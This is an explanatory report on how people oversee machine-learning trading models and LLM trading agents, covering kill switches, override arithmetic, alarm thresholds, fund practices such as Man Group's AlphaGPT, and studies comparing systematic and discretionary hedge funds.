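# Human oversight of machine-learning trading models: where it adds value and where it does not

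## What do people do around a machine-learning trading model?

A machine-learning trading model is a program that finds patterns in past market data and uses them to predict which assets will rise or fall in price. Its basic output is a signal, a number that predicts an asset's future return and so suggests a trade. In systematic trading, firms follow fixed rules or models with little daily human intervention, while in discretionary trading, people decide case by case. The two overlap, because people also choose the data for a systematic model, decide how much money it may risk and can switch it off.

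Traders call it an override when a person changes or cancels what the model would have done. To find out whether overrides help, a firm needs a shadow portfolio, which records what the model would have earned had nobody intervened. Two common measures for this comparison are alpha and the Sharpe ratio. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what exposure to known market risks would have earned. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, so the steadier of two strategies with the same average return scores higher.

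### One trade, from data to execution

Pairs trading, an old systematic strategy, makes the steps easy to follow. Binxu Lei (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Statistical Arbitrage*, describes it as the typical case of statistical arbitrage, the family of strategies that bet on temporary mispricing between related assets. A pair might be two companies in the same industry whose shares have long moved together.

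People first decide which markets and years of data to include, which suppliers to trust and whether to add other material such as news text. These choices limit what the model can learn, since a model trained only on calm years has no example of a panic. Software then collects the two price histories, removes errors and fills gaps.

The model computes a signal from the prices. In the simplest version, it tracks the spread s = p₁ − βp₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two share prices and β is the number of shares of the second company that best offsets one share of the first. If the spread tends to return to its mean, a wide gap between the two is an opportunity to trade. A typical rule in Lei's account triggers a trade once the spread is one and a half standard deviations from its mean. Suppose the mean is $2, the standard deviation is $1 and today's spread is $4. The spread is two standard deviations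 above its mean, so the rule triggers a sale of the first share and a purchase of the second. A machine-learning version replaces the fixed threshold with a forecast of the next spread, computed from inputs such as past spreads, returns and trading volume.

People do most of their work on a signal before it goes live. Researchers simulate the strategy on past data (a backtest) and look for overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns that do not recur. They may also demand an economic rationale, which explains why the signal should predict returns in terms of risk, behaviour or market structure. Once the signal is live, a person can still reject a single trade. For example, if the spread is wide because somebody has just offered to buy the first company at a high price, there is little reason to expect it to close.

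Next the system turns signals into a portfolio. Lei gives one sizing rule that divides a target level of risk by the asset's current volatility, so the position halves when volatility doubles. People choose the target, cap single positions and set loss limits, often using value at risk (the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on, say, one day in twenty) and conditional value at risk (the average loss on those worst days). The Dutch asset manager Robeco (2026) lists portfolio constraints, mandate boundaries and human sign-off among the things that may distinguish firms once everybody has access to similar models. A portfolio manager may also shrink a position because too many other funds seem to hold it. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, warns that dozens of funds building signals on the same two or three foundation models will end up in the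 same positions, and a model that has data only on its own firm's positions will not detect the overlap.

The last steps are placing and executing the order. A single large order would move the price against the buyer, so software splits it up and picks times and trading venues. Algorithms accounted for half of cash-market turnover on India's National Stock Exchange in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 17% in 2011, according to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*. People set maximum order sizes and acceptable price ranges, and watch the trades come in. They also hold a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. European and US rules require this control in some form. It does not close positions the firm already holds, so somebody still has to decide whether to keep or sell the shares.

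A newer kind of system, the LLM trading agent, runs these steps together. It is a large language model with tools to gather information and to propose or place trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent takes in market data and records of past trades, reasons its way to a candidate action, checks it, sends orders under risk constraints and adjusts to the result. When separate programs did this work, a person could inspect what passed between them, but a firm using an agent has to build such checkpoints deliberately. Xia and colleagues also found explicit transaction costs in 47 of the 80 systems whose trades researchers had evaluated in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Profits reported for the others may not hold up in real trading.

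### How much time there is to think

An automated market maker, a firm that constantly quotes prices at which it will buy and sell and earns the difference, can revise its quotes within microseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light on a screen, and much longer to understand what it means, so nobody can approve the quotes one by one. People can set limits beforehand on how many shares the program may accumulate and how much it may lose before it must stop. They can also watch the totals and step in after seconds or minutes, but some of the damage will already have happened.

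A pairs trade that runs for several days leaves more time for human review. Staff can check the unusual items on the day's list before the market opens and let the rest pass. A macro fund, which bets on currencies, interest rates or whole stock markets, may hold a position for months, so its investment committee can debate each one, ask for more evidence and revisit it the following week.

However, delaying a trade for review can reduce its profit. If a signal's expected gain is 0.10% and half of that disappears within an hour, a one-hour review costs 0.05% on every good trade. The review is worthwhile only if the reviewers stop enough bad trades to make up for that loss. With a signal whose gain develops over three months, an hour's delay costs almost nothing.

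These limits apply to single trades, not to the design of the system. People spend weeks building and testing even the fastest strategy, and they have time to examine it before it sends its first order.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Human oversight of a trading model takes three forms, and they differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, as practitioners call it, a person must approve each trade before it goes out. If that person is distracted, the firm misses trades. The more serious weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can turn approval into a formality.

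When people monitor the system with the power to intervene, it trades unless somebody stops it. This suits faster strategies and needs fewer people, but if the supervisor is distracted, errors continue.

People exercise their judgement before trading starts by setting objectives and limits, which software then enforces at machine speed, even while everybody is asleep. This works only for dangers that somebody foresaw and could express as a number.

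Most firms mix the three. In the pairs trade above, a committee might approve the signal once, a risk team might cap the position, and a trader might watch the execution. Some regulators and firms now put less weight on case-by-case approval. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants firms to set clear objectives, define which data and actions an AI system may use, and keep effective means of monitoring and intervention, in proportion to the system's authority and potential impact. It does not ask for human approval of every output or action, the news site HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. Britain's central bank held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the rise of AI agents had challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.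 Members of a public-private forum run by the same bank suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). These are all opinions about what is workable, and none comes with a measurement of how well the alternatives perform.

### Five strengths claimed for people

Lei's review has the fullest list of what people are supposed to add. It lists five human strengths, most of which are meant to offset a weakness that the review attributes to machine-learning models.

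- Macro judgement: people can quickly see how a policy, a geopolitical event or a new regulation may change the structure of a market. Models often rest on the assumption that future data will resemble past data, so their signals can fail after a regime change, a shift in how markets behave that makes relationships learned from past data unreliable.
- Reading news in context: background knowledge of companies and industries helps people tell substantial information from false noise, which can mislead a model into a bad trade.
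- Setting risk limits: people can impose hard caps on positions, daily losses and falls from a previous peak. A model built to maximise expected return may otherwise run up exposure to rare but very large losses.
- Intervening in extreme events: when prices swing violently or an algorithm misbehaves, people can trigger an emergency stop, close positions in stages and change how orders go out.
- Checking economic rationale: experts can look at which inputs drive a signal, using tools such as SHAP values that divide a prediction among its inputs, and reject signals that make no economic sense and probably reflect overfitting.

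Lei uses this list to derive a design in which the model generates signals and people work at fixed points around it. A risk team regularly adjusts the limits, and reviewers approve high-confidence signals that carry high risk. People also step in when a detector picks up market turmoil, and experts periodically review the logic of the signals. Records of each human correction then go back into the model's training data. A mistaken correction would teach the model the mistake, so Lei expects improvement only where the corrections rest on sound judgement.

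The paper reviews literature and tests no trading system. Lei calls the framework an "analytical blueprint rather than an empirically validated trading system" and leaves performance evaluation to future research. The review started from 455 database records and kept 52 studies. Lei dropped 48 papers at the last stage, 13 of them because they neglected operational risk and human governance. Excluding papers for that reason makes the review likely to find that supervision is important. Lei also removed 115 records on high-frequency market making, so the conclusions do not cover the fastest markets, where approval by a person is impossible anyway.

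The evidence that people are hard to replace comes largely from outside trading. Lei cites Chen and Huang (2025) on banks' credit-loss models during the COVID-19 crisis and Bao and Huang (2021) on online lending in the same period. Both concern loans, which a lender can reassess over weeks, and neither involves a trader overruling a model in a falling market. A third citation, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares the creativity of people and language models and finds similar averages, with people ahead among the most original answers. Lei takes this as a sign that people remain relatively irreplaceable in handling risk, but a creativity test is weak evidence for that. The five strengths are plausible, but each could hold only in some settings, and the review doesn't provide a way to tell which.

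### What funds do now

Man Group, the world's largest listed hedge fund firm, has described its use of AI in unusual detail. Its Boston-based unit Man Numeric, which picks stocks with quantitative models, built a system called AlphaGPT that searches data for ideas, writes code for possible strategies and backtests them, Bloomberg Law reported in *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). According to Republic World's summary of an article Man Group published in November 2025, one AI agent proposes hypotheses, another turns them into working code, and a third applies statistical tests, risk checks and checks of economic reasoning. A coordinating program manages the three agents and adds safeguards against invented content. One failure Man Group flags is drift, in which the system implements a slightly different idea from the one it proposed.

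The system logs every assumption and decision step so that staff can review them afterwards. An investment committee judges the economic rationale, technology teams separately check the code, and a signal from AlphaGPT must meet the same thresholds as one from a human researcher. According to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*, Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, has said that human committees still vet such strategies before they reach the market. The committee approves each signal rather than each trade, so an approved signal may generate many orders that nobody reviews individually.

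Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager, says the firm has approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. Without the number of rejected signals, it is unclear how much the committee filters out. The financial benefit is also unsettled. Antoine Forterre, the firm's chief financial and operating officer, told a conference that he was "tremendously excited" about agentic AI as a source of both efficiency and alpha (FIA, *Man Group's Forterre*, 2026). Collier and Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, were more reserved in an interview. Spending on language models has multiplied but still lacks a defined financial payoff, according to The Transcript Desk's summary of the interview, *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. The summary also reports that trading hypotheses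 need a written economic rationale and that new recruits must learn to supervise automation from end to end.

Other large funds set similar limits. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which relays a Business Insider report, covers executives' remarks at a Bloomberg conference in New York in October 2026. They said that some investment teams at Citadel had built AI versions of themselves that carry out independent research, and that Bridgewater was spreading its AI research methods across the firm. Citadel encourages its fundamental investors, who study individual companies, to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to let it form an investment thesis on its own. It also keeps its agents inside designated environments. A Bridgewater partner said that nobody had yet worked out how to ensure that autonomous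 agents do not expose the firm to security or operational risks. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", by which he meant employees growing too dependent on AI output. His concern is more about the supervisors than the machines, and it applies to Man Group's own committees.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese portal 凤凰网 relays in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The statement probably concerns newer AI agents rather than every statistical model, since firms already widely let algorithms place orders.

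### How much AI in finance decides without a person

The broadest figures on autonomy come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms about AI. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 respondents, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Most of the detailed findings are based on the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

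Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

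The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but that was a share of AI use cases and the newer figure is a share of firms, so together they do not show that autonomy has stood still. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that 55% of use cases in the 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people handling critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. Both surveys rely on firms' own reports and cover the whole financial sector, in which trading models are a small part.

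The 2026 survey also bears on how well people can oversee their systems. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances of safety.

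## When can a person improve on a model that forecasts better than they do?

Simple statistical rules often predict better than experts. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies, spanning 56 years, that compared mental health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. In the most stringent sample, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If trading is similar, a firm with a good model will often employ reviewers who forecast worse than the model.

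Those reviewers may still be useful. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm an organisation can deploy, not which is better on average. People can help when they have information missing from the algorithm's data. How much they help depends on how often they have such information, and on how much they cost the firm when they wrongly think they have it.

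### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A statistical model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the model, however accurate it is on average, and predict that the person will stay home. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), the equivalent in business forecasting might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion.

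The broken leg justifies an override because the model lacks that fact and the fact almost settles the outcome by itself. Few facts about a share price meet both conditions. Markets also differ from the cinema example because other traders read the same news. By the time a reviewer has read a profit warning, the price has probably fallen, and the warning no longer helps to predict what the share will do next.

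This difficulty does not arise with the takeover bid in a pairs trade, because the reviewer only needs to know more than a model that uses just prices, not more than the market. Such overrides are easier to defend than those based on a personal view of where the price is heading.

### Why people find too many exceptions

Almost every case looks special when examined closely. Meehl quotes another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who objected to applying group statistics to individuals. Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that other facts about the person may change the estimate. But every trade has some unusual feature, so a reviewer who sets the model aside whenever one turns up will do so constantly.

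Market noise makes the habit of overriding a model hard to unlearn. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, calculates that a manager with good forecasting skill gets the direction of a share's return, relative to the market, right only 51.6% of the time. Someone who cancelled that manager's trades at random would find that about 48% of them would have lost money, before costs. Those vetoes would look wise afterwards, and people tend to remember them. The firm won't see the profits it missed on the other cancelled trades unless it tracks them in a shadow portfolio.

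People also find it hard to switch between trusting a model and overruling it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people often combine their own judgement with the algorithm's recommendation. As a result, they rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is worth more and too little when it is worth less. A half-and-half compromise is wrong both in a broken-leg case, which calls for ignoring the model altogether, and on an ordinary day, when the reviewer has no extra information.

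The kind of information a person has also matters. The experiments reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* suggest that people use extra numbers poorly, especially when the relationship is nonlinear. An adequate statistical model would handle such numbers easily, so a firm is better off adding them to the model. Participants did better with soft information, such as verbal reports, and in some experiments they used the correct items well and quickly recognised the incorrect ones. The experiments covered business forecasts, where nobody trades against the forecaster.

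### How much a weaker forecaster can add

Broken-leg cases are rare. More often, an analyst has an opinion on every share the model covers, and the value of those opinions can be calculated. The usual measure of skill is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between a forecast and the return that follows. A value of 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect foresight. Kahn rates 0.05 as good and 0.10 as great, which gives an idea of how hard returns are to predict. For small values, the share of forecasts with the right sign is about ½ + IC/π, so an analyst with an IC of 0.02 gets the direction right 50.6% of the time.

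Suppose the model has a coefficient of a and the person a coefficient of b, and their forecasts have a correlation of r with each other. If the firm puts both forecasts on the same scale and weights them in the best possible way, the combined coefficient is

√[(a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)]

This is the standard formula for the correlation between an outcome and the best linear combination of two predictors. Investment firms have worked on combining forecasts for decades. MSCI's *Combined Forecasts* (1988), for example, turns each forecast into a portfolio and selects the mix with the highest ratio of return to risk. In *Alpha Combinations, Part 1*, the pseudonymous blogger delphicalpha gives a formula of the same form for the Sharpe ratios of two strategies and credits it to a textbook by Grinold and Kahn.

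The table shows the result for a model with a = 0.05 and a person with b = 0.02 at three values of r. It also shows the result if the firm simply averages the two forecasts.

| Correlation between the forecasts (r) | Best weight on the person | Combined coefficient, best weights | Combined coefficient, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.050 | 0.042 |

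If the person's forecasts are uncorrelated with the model's, combining the two raises the coefficient from 0.050 to 0.054, a gain of about 8%. At a correlation of 0.4, the gain is zero. Rearranging the formula shows that the square of the combined coefficient exceeds a² by (b − ra)²/(1 − r²), where ra is the skill the person would show merely by echoing the model. At a correlation of 0.4, ra is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which is all the skill the person has.

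A person therefore improves on the model when b is greater than ra. If b is smaller, the formula still produces a gain, but only by giving the person's forecast a negative weight. The firm would then be betting partly against its own analyst, and it would need very reliable estimates of all three numbers to risk that.

Equal weighting does worse than the model alone in every row, even when the two forecasts are unrelated. A committee that gives the analyst and the model equal weight can lose money even if the analyst has skill. Firms also have some control over r. An analyst who sees the model's forecast first will probably move towards it, so it makes sense to have analysts record their own forecast first.

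The number of forecasts matters as much as their quality. Kahn shows this with the information ratio, which is like the Sharpe ratio but counts only return and risk that do not come from the market or another benchmark. It equals the information coefficient, which measures forecasting skill, times the square root of the number of independent bets per year, times a transfer coefficient between 0 and 1 for how closely the real portfolio follows the forecasts. In one of Kahn's examples, a stock picker with an information coefficient of 0.05 and a transfer coefficient of 0.35 makes 2,000 bets a year and gets a ratio of 0.78. In another, a market timer with twice the skill and a transfer coefficient of 0.6 makes only four bets a year and gets a ratio of 0.12.

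The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer. If the analyst in the table gives independent opinions on all 2,000 of the stock picker's bets, the ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.84. If the analyst has time for only 200, it rises to 0.79. A reviewer with modest skill has to cover many trades to make a noticeable difference, or be right about something large if they review only a few.

The formula assumes the person is equally skilled on every trade, so it undervalues someone who has no special knowledge on most days but knows a decisive fact on a few. Their average coefficient would be low, so the formula would give them a small weight on every trade, when the right weight is zero on ordinary days and 100% on the exceptional ones. A right to veto trades suits this kind of knowledge better than averaging the person's forecast with the model's, provided they use it rarely.

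### When to stop a model

Stopping the whole system is the most drastic veto. Suppose an alarm has gone off and somebody must decide whether to halt trading. Let p be the chance that the model has really failed, L the loss that a stop would avoid in that case, and G the profit that the firm would forgo if the model is sound. On average, a stop saves pL and costs (1 − p)G. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or

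p > G / (G + L)

If L is 8% of the fund and G is 1%, the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. If the chance of failure is 15%, the firm should stop the model, even though it is probably fine.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two expressions are identical when L replaces B and G replaces H.

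The rule depends on accurate estimates of L and G. A kill switch leaves existing positions open, so L should include only losses that the stop would prevent. If the firm also sells its positions and pays a trading cost C whether or not the model has failed, the threshold becomes (G + C)/(G + L). A cost of 0.5% raises the threshold from 11% to 17%. G can also be much larger than an ordinary day's profit when prices are likely to rebound, as they did after the sudden losses of quantitative share funds in August 2007. If G is 4%, the threshold with no trading cost is 33%.

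A subtler problem arises when "the model has stopped working" means only that it is losing money, as it often does. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic treatment threshold does not apply when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the outcome then counts twice, in both the probability and the harm. A software fault that staff can find in the order logs avoids this problem, since they can diagnose it without looking at profits. When the outcome does define the disease, Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend treating if the risk without treatment is higher than the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. By the same rule, if stopping a model costs 1% and would prevent half of the coming loss, the firm should stop when it expects to lose more than 2% by carrying on.

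### Most alarms are false

People tend to overestimate p because they forget how rare real failures are. Suppose a model fails on 1 trading day in 500, and the alarm catches 80% of the failures but also goes off on 5% of normal days. Over 10,000 days, or about 40 years of trading, the model fails 20 times and the alarm catches 16 of those failures. It also goes off on 499 of the 9,980 normal days. Only 16 of the 515 alarms, about 3%, are real.

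That is far below the 11% threshold, so the firm should not stop trading on this alarm alone. If it stopped at every such alarm, it would avoid 16 losses of 8%, totaling 128% of the fund, and forgo 499 profits of 1%, totaling 499%, ignoring compounding.

Now suppose the alarm goes off on only 1% of normal days. That gives about 100 false alarms and 16 real ones, so the chance that an alarm is real rises to 14%. Stopping is now the right decision, but the benefit is small. The firm avoids 128% in losses and forgoes 100% in profits, a net gain of 28% over 40 years, or 0.7% a year. Stopping breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, or roughly three normal days a year, which a nervous supervisor could easily exceed.

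The same applies to diagnostic tests. According to a medical text from the National Academies Press, a test is useful only if its result moves the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In the text's example, the probability is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, so the test doesn't change the decision of a doctor who would treat in both cases.

An alarm that is real 3% of the time can still justify a closer look. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and can test further in between. In trading, the further test might be a quick comparison of the orders sent with the orders intended. Suppose this second check also catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm 5% of the time.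 It would flag about 13 of the 16 real alarms and 25 of the 499 false ones, so an alarm flagged by both checks would have a 34% chance of being real.

The drawback is that the two checks together catch only 64% of failures, and losses may grow during the second check. The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is doubtful in a market panic, when a price monitor and a frightened trader may both react to the same fall.

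### Measuring an intervention

How far a firm can trust its shadow portfolio depends partly on when it records the model's proposed orders. The system should save every order, with its size and time, before anybody can change it. The shadow portfolio then carries its own positions forward from day to day, because cancelling a purchase on Monday also changes what the model would have sold on Thursday.

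A shadow portfolio must also include realistic trading costs. Suppose the live fund earned 9% and the model's proposed trades would have earned 10% before costs. If commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices would have taken 0.6 percentage points, and the model's larger orders would have cost another 0.7 by moving prices against the fund, the model alone would have earned 8.7%. The reviewers therefore added 0.3 points, although a comparison that ignored the model's costs would show them losing one point. Kahn notes that a real portfolio typically has a much lower information ratio than a paper version free of costs and constraints, so the shadow portfolio also needs the same position limits as the live one. Otherwise the firm will blame its reviewers for losses that the limits caused.

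Market impact, the effect of a trade on the price, can also make the reviewers' decisions look better than they were. If a frightened manager sells a large holding, the sale pushes the price down. The shadow portfolio still holds the shares and records a loss, so the manager appears to have avoided a fall that they partly caused. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Forecasting Skill in Financial Markets* points to a similar gap in the theory of the information coefficient, which usually assumes that one investor's trades have no effect on other market participants. The error is minor for a small fund in heavily traded shares, but for a large fund selling quickly in a crisis it could be bigger than the effect the firm is trying to measure.

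A firm could avoid part of the problem with a small experiment in which the system ignores a randomly chosen tenth of reviewers' vetoes. The firm would then see the actual profits and losses on trades that its reviewers wanted to cancel. This suits routine vetoes on small positions, but not emergency stops, which no firm would ignore at random.

### How long proof takes

Even a perfect shadow portfolio gives an answer slowly. Treat the interventions as a strategy of their own, usually called an overlay, whose return is the live portfolio's return minus the shadow's. The overlay's Sharpe ratio S is the average of that difference divided by its volatility (the risk-free rate cancels out, since both portfolios would earn it). The test of whether the average differs from zero uses the t-statistic, which divides the average by its standard error. With T years of data the standard error is the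 annual volatility divided by √T, so

t = S × √T

Researchers usually require a t-statistic of at least 1.96, because a worthless overlay would produce one that far from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. An overlay with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.3 needs (1.96/0.3)² years, or about 43, to reach that threshold on average. Even then, it has only about a 50% chance of passing, because luck will leave its measured ratio below the true one about half the time. The firm needs about 87 years of returns for an 80% chance of passing. Measuring returns daily instead of yearly does not reduce this, because the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which offsets the larger number of observations.

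A ratio of 0.3 is a respectable result for human judgement. Kahn's formula, which assumes perfect implementation, requires an information coefficient of 0.10, which Kahn calls great, on nine independent decisions a year to reach it. It would take the same 43 years to prove that an equally harmful overlay does damage, so a bad committee can stay in place for a whole career.

Firms that compare many managers can also mistake luck for skill. Among 20 managers whose overrides add no value, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach a t-statistic of 1.96 by luck. The firm will probably give that manager more freedom to override.

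More decisions bring an answer sooner. With the same skill and 100 independent overrides a year, the Sharpe ratio is 1.0 and the expected wait falls to about four years. Companies that forecast sales make thousands of such adjustments, which is why much of the field evidence on overrides comes from them rather than funds. An emergency stop that a firm needs once every two years will never build up a comparable record. The firm has to judge it by the size of the loss it can prevent and how often it raises a false alarm, and can test both in simulations and drills before a real failure.

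## Do funds and trading systems with more human discretion earn more?

Few firms publish a shadow portfolio, so researchers usually estimate the value of human judgement by comparing the returns of systematic and discretionary hedge funds. The best-known study found little difference after adjusting for risk. Later studies disagree about whether systematic funds have an advantage, and in which markets.

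### Hedge funds from 1996 to 2014

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, used data from Hedge Fund Research (HFR), a company that collects the returns funds choose to report. They started with 2,182 macro funds and 6,955 equity funds, which typically buy some shares and bet against others. HFR classified the main macro funds as systematic or discretionary, but not the equity funds. The researchers therefore compared the descriptions of the two kinds of macro fund and picked six words or word stems that were at least four times as common in the systematic funds' descriptions: algorithm, approx, computer, model, statistical and system. They counted a fund as systematic if its description contained any of the six, and as discretionary otherwise. They left out "quantitative", which was only 1.7 times as common in the systematic descriptions because many people who choose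 their own trades also work with numbers.

To compare the groups fairly, the researchers removed the part of each group's return that an investor could have earned from simple strategies already well known in 1996:

R = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + β₈F₈ + ε

Here R is the group's average monthly return above the short-term interest rate. F₁ to F₈ are the returns of eight simple strategies, such as holding US shares, holding government bonds, or buying shares that have recently risen and selling those that have fallen. Each β measures how strongly the group's return moved with one of these strategies. Alpha (α) is the average monthly return that the strategies do not explain, and ε is the remainder in a given month. Dividing alpha by the volatility of ε gives the appraisal ratio, which works like a Sharpe ratio for the unexplained return. The table gives annual figures after fees.

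| Group | Return above interest rate | Alpha | Volatility of unexplained return | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The two equity groups had almost the same alpha. Among macro funds, the systematic group's alpha was 3.28 percentage points a year higher, but its returns were more than twice as volatile, and the t-statistic of the gap was only 1.66. It would take about 26 years of data for a gap of this size and steadiness to reach a t-statistic of 1.96 on average, and the sample covers less than 19 years.

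Much of the macro gap also comes from the risk adjustment. One of the eight strategies buys options that pay off when US shares move sharply in either direction. Like most insurance, it loses money on average. Systematic macro funds behaved partly as if they held such options. The regression estimates that this cost them 3.21% a year, compared with 1.28% for discretionary macro funds. The adjustment adds these costs back, although the funds did not earn this money, and the 1.93-point difference makes up more than half of the gap in alpha. An investor who wants protection against crashes may find this adjustment reasonable.

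Harvey and colleagues also excluded trend following in futures markets from the eight strategies, because researchers documented it only much later. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, so some of their alpha may come from a simple rule that other investors can now copy.

All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, and Rattray was its chief investment officer. Man Group sells systematic funds, so it benefits from a finding that they are no worse. The four wrote partly in response to investors who avoided such funds. However, they did not claim that systematic funds are intrinsically better, and they published the weak t-statistic.

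The choice of manager mattered more than the choice of style. Within each of the four groups, the fund at the 75th percentile had an alpha 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points a year higher than the fund at the 25th, although part of that spread is luck.

### Which funds count as systematic?

Results like these depend on how researchers label the funds. Chuang and Kuan (2019), in *Systematic and Discretionary Hedge Funds*, used the same database but replaced the list of six words with a machine-learning classifier. They trained it on descriptions of macro funds that HFR had already labelled, then applied it to equity funds. Systematic equity funds averaged an alpha of 4.61% a year, against 3.17% for discretionary ones. Further tests favoured systematic equity funds across the whole range of results, but showed no clear order among macro funds. This nearly reverses the earlier pattern, in which only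 macro funds showed a gap.

The classifier put 1,371 of 2,149 equity funds, or 64%, in the systematic group. Six years later, *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models* (Chuang and Kuan, 2025) repeated the classification with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, and classified only 1,177 of 3,905 equity funds, or 30%, as systematic. The second sample is larger and starts two years earlier, but these differences can hardly explain such a large fall.

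The older classifier seems to have gone wrong by relying most on phrases such as "global macro", "emerging market" and "fixed income", which describe what a fund trades rather than how it makes decisions. It labelled as systematic 62% of the funds that HFR lists under Fundamental Value, whose managers look for cheap companies by studying their accounts. FinBERT labelled 24% of them as systematic. FinBERT also agreed with HFR's labels for 93% of the macro funds held back for testing, but there are no such labels for checking its results on equity funds.

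The 2025 results are mixed too. Chuang and Kuan counted the funds whose positive alpha was too large to attribute to luck, using a test that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. With a seven-factor risk adjustment, 24.6% of systematic equity funds passed, compared with 22.8% of discretionary ones. Among macro funds, 15.4% of discretionary funds passed, compared with 10.0% of systematic ones, even though the systematic funds had a higher average alpha. Fewer systematic macro funds may have passed because their returns are more volatile, which makes skill harder to tell from luck. The averages may be unreliable, because the paper reports excess returns of about 45% for both styles, which looks like 0.45% a month in the wrong units.

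Labelling errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the funds in each group belong in the other, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.2. Harvey's word list labelled as systematic only 68% of the macro funds that HFR considers systematic, and 18% of those it considers discretionary. Mislabelling may therefore explain some of the similarity between the two styles. In Harvey's study, HFR's own labels gave comparable results for macro funds, but no equivalent check was possible for equity funds.

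### Funds that use AI

*Man versus machine* (Grobys, Kolari and Niang, 2022) sorted hedge funds into four groups by level of automation and found that the most automated group beat the group with the most human involvement by at least 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. According to the news site Such Science, the sample contained 826 funds that traded mainly US shares between September 2006 and January 2021, and funds using AI earned 0.74% to 0.79% a month while discretionary funds earned 0.23% to 0.28%. Funds that combined systematic and discretionary methods did worst, from which the researchers inferred that mixing human and automated decisions is inferior to relying mainly on either.

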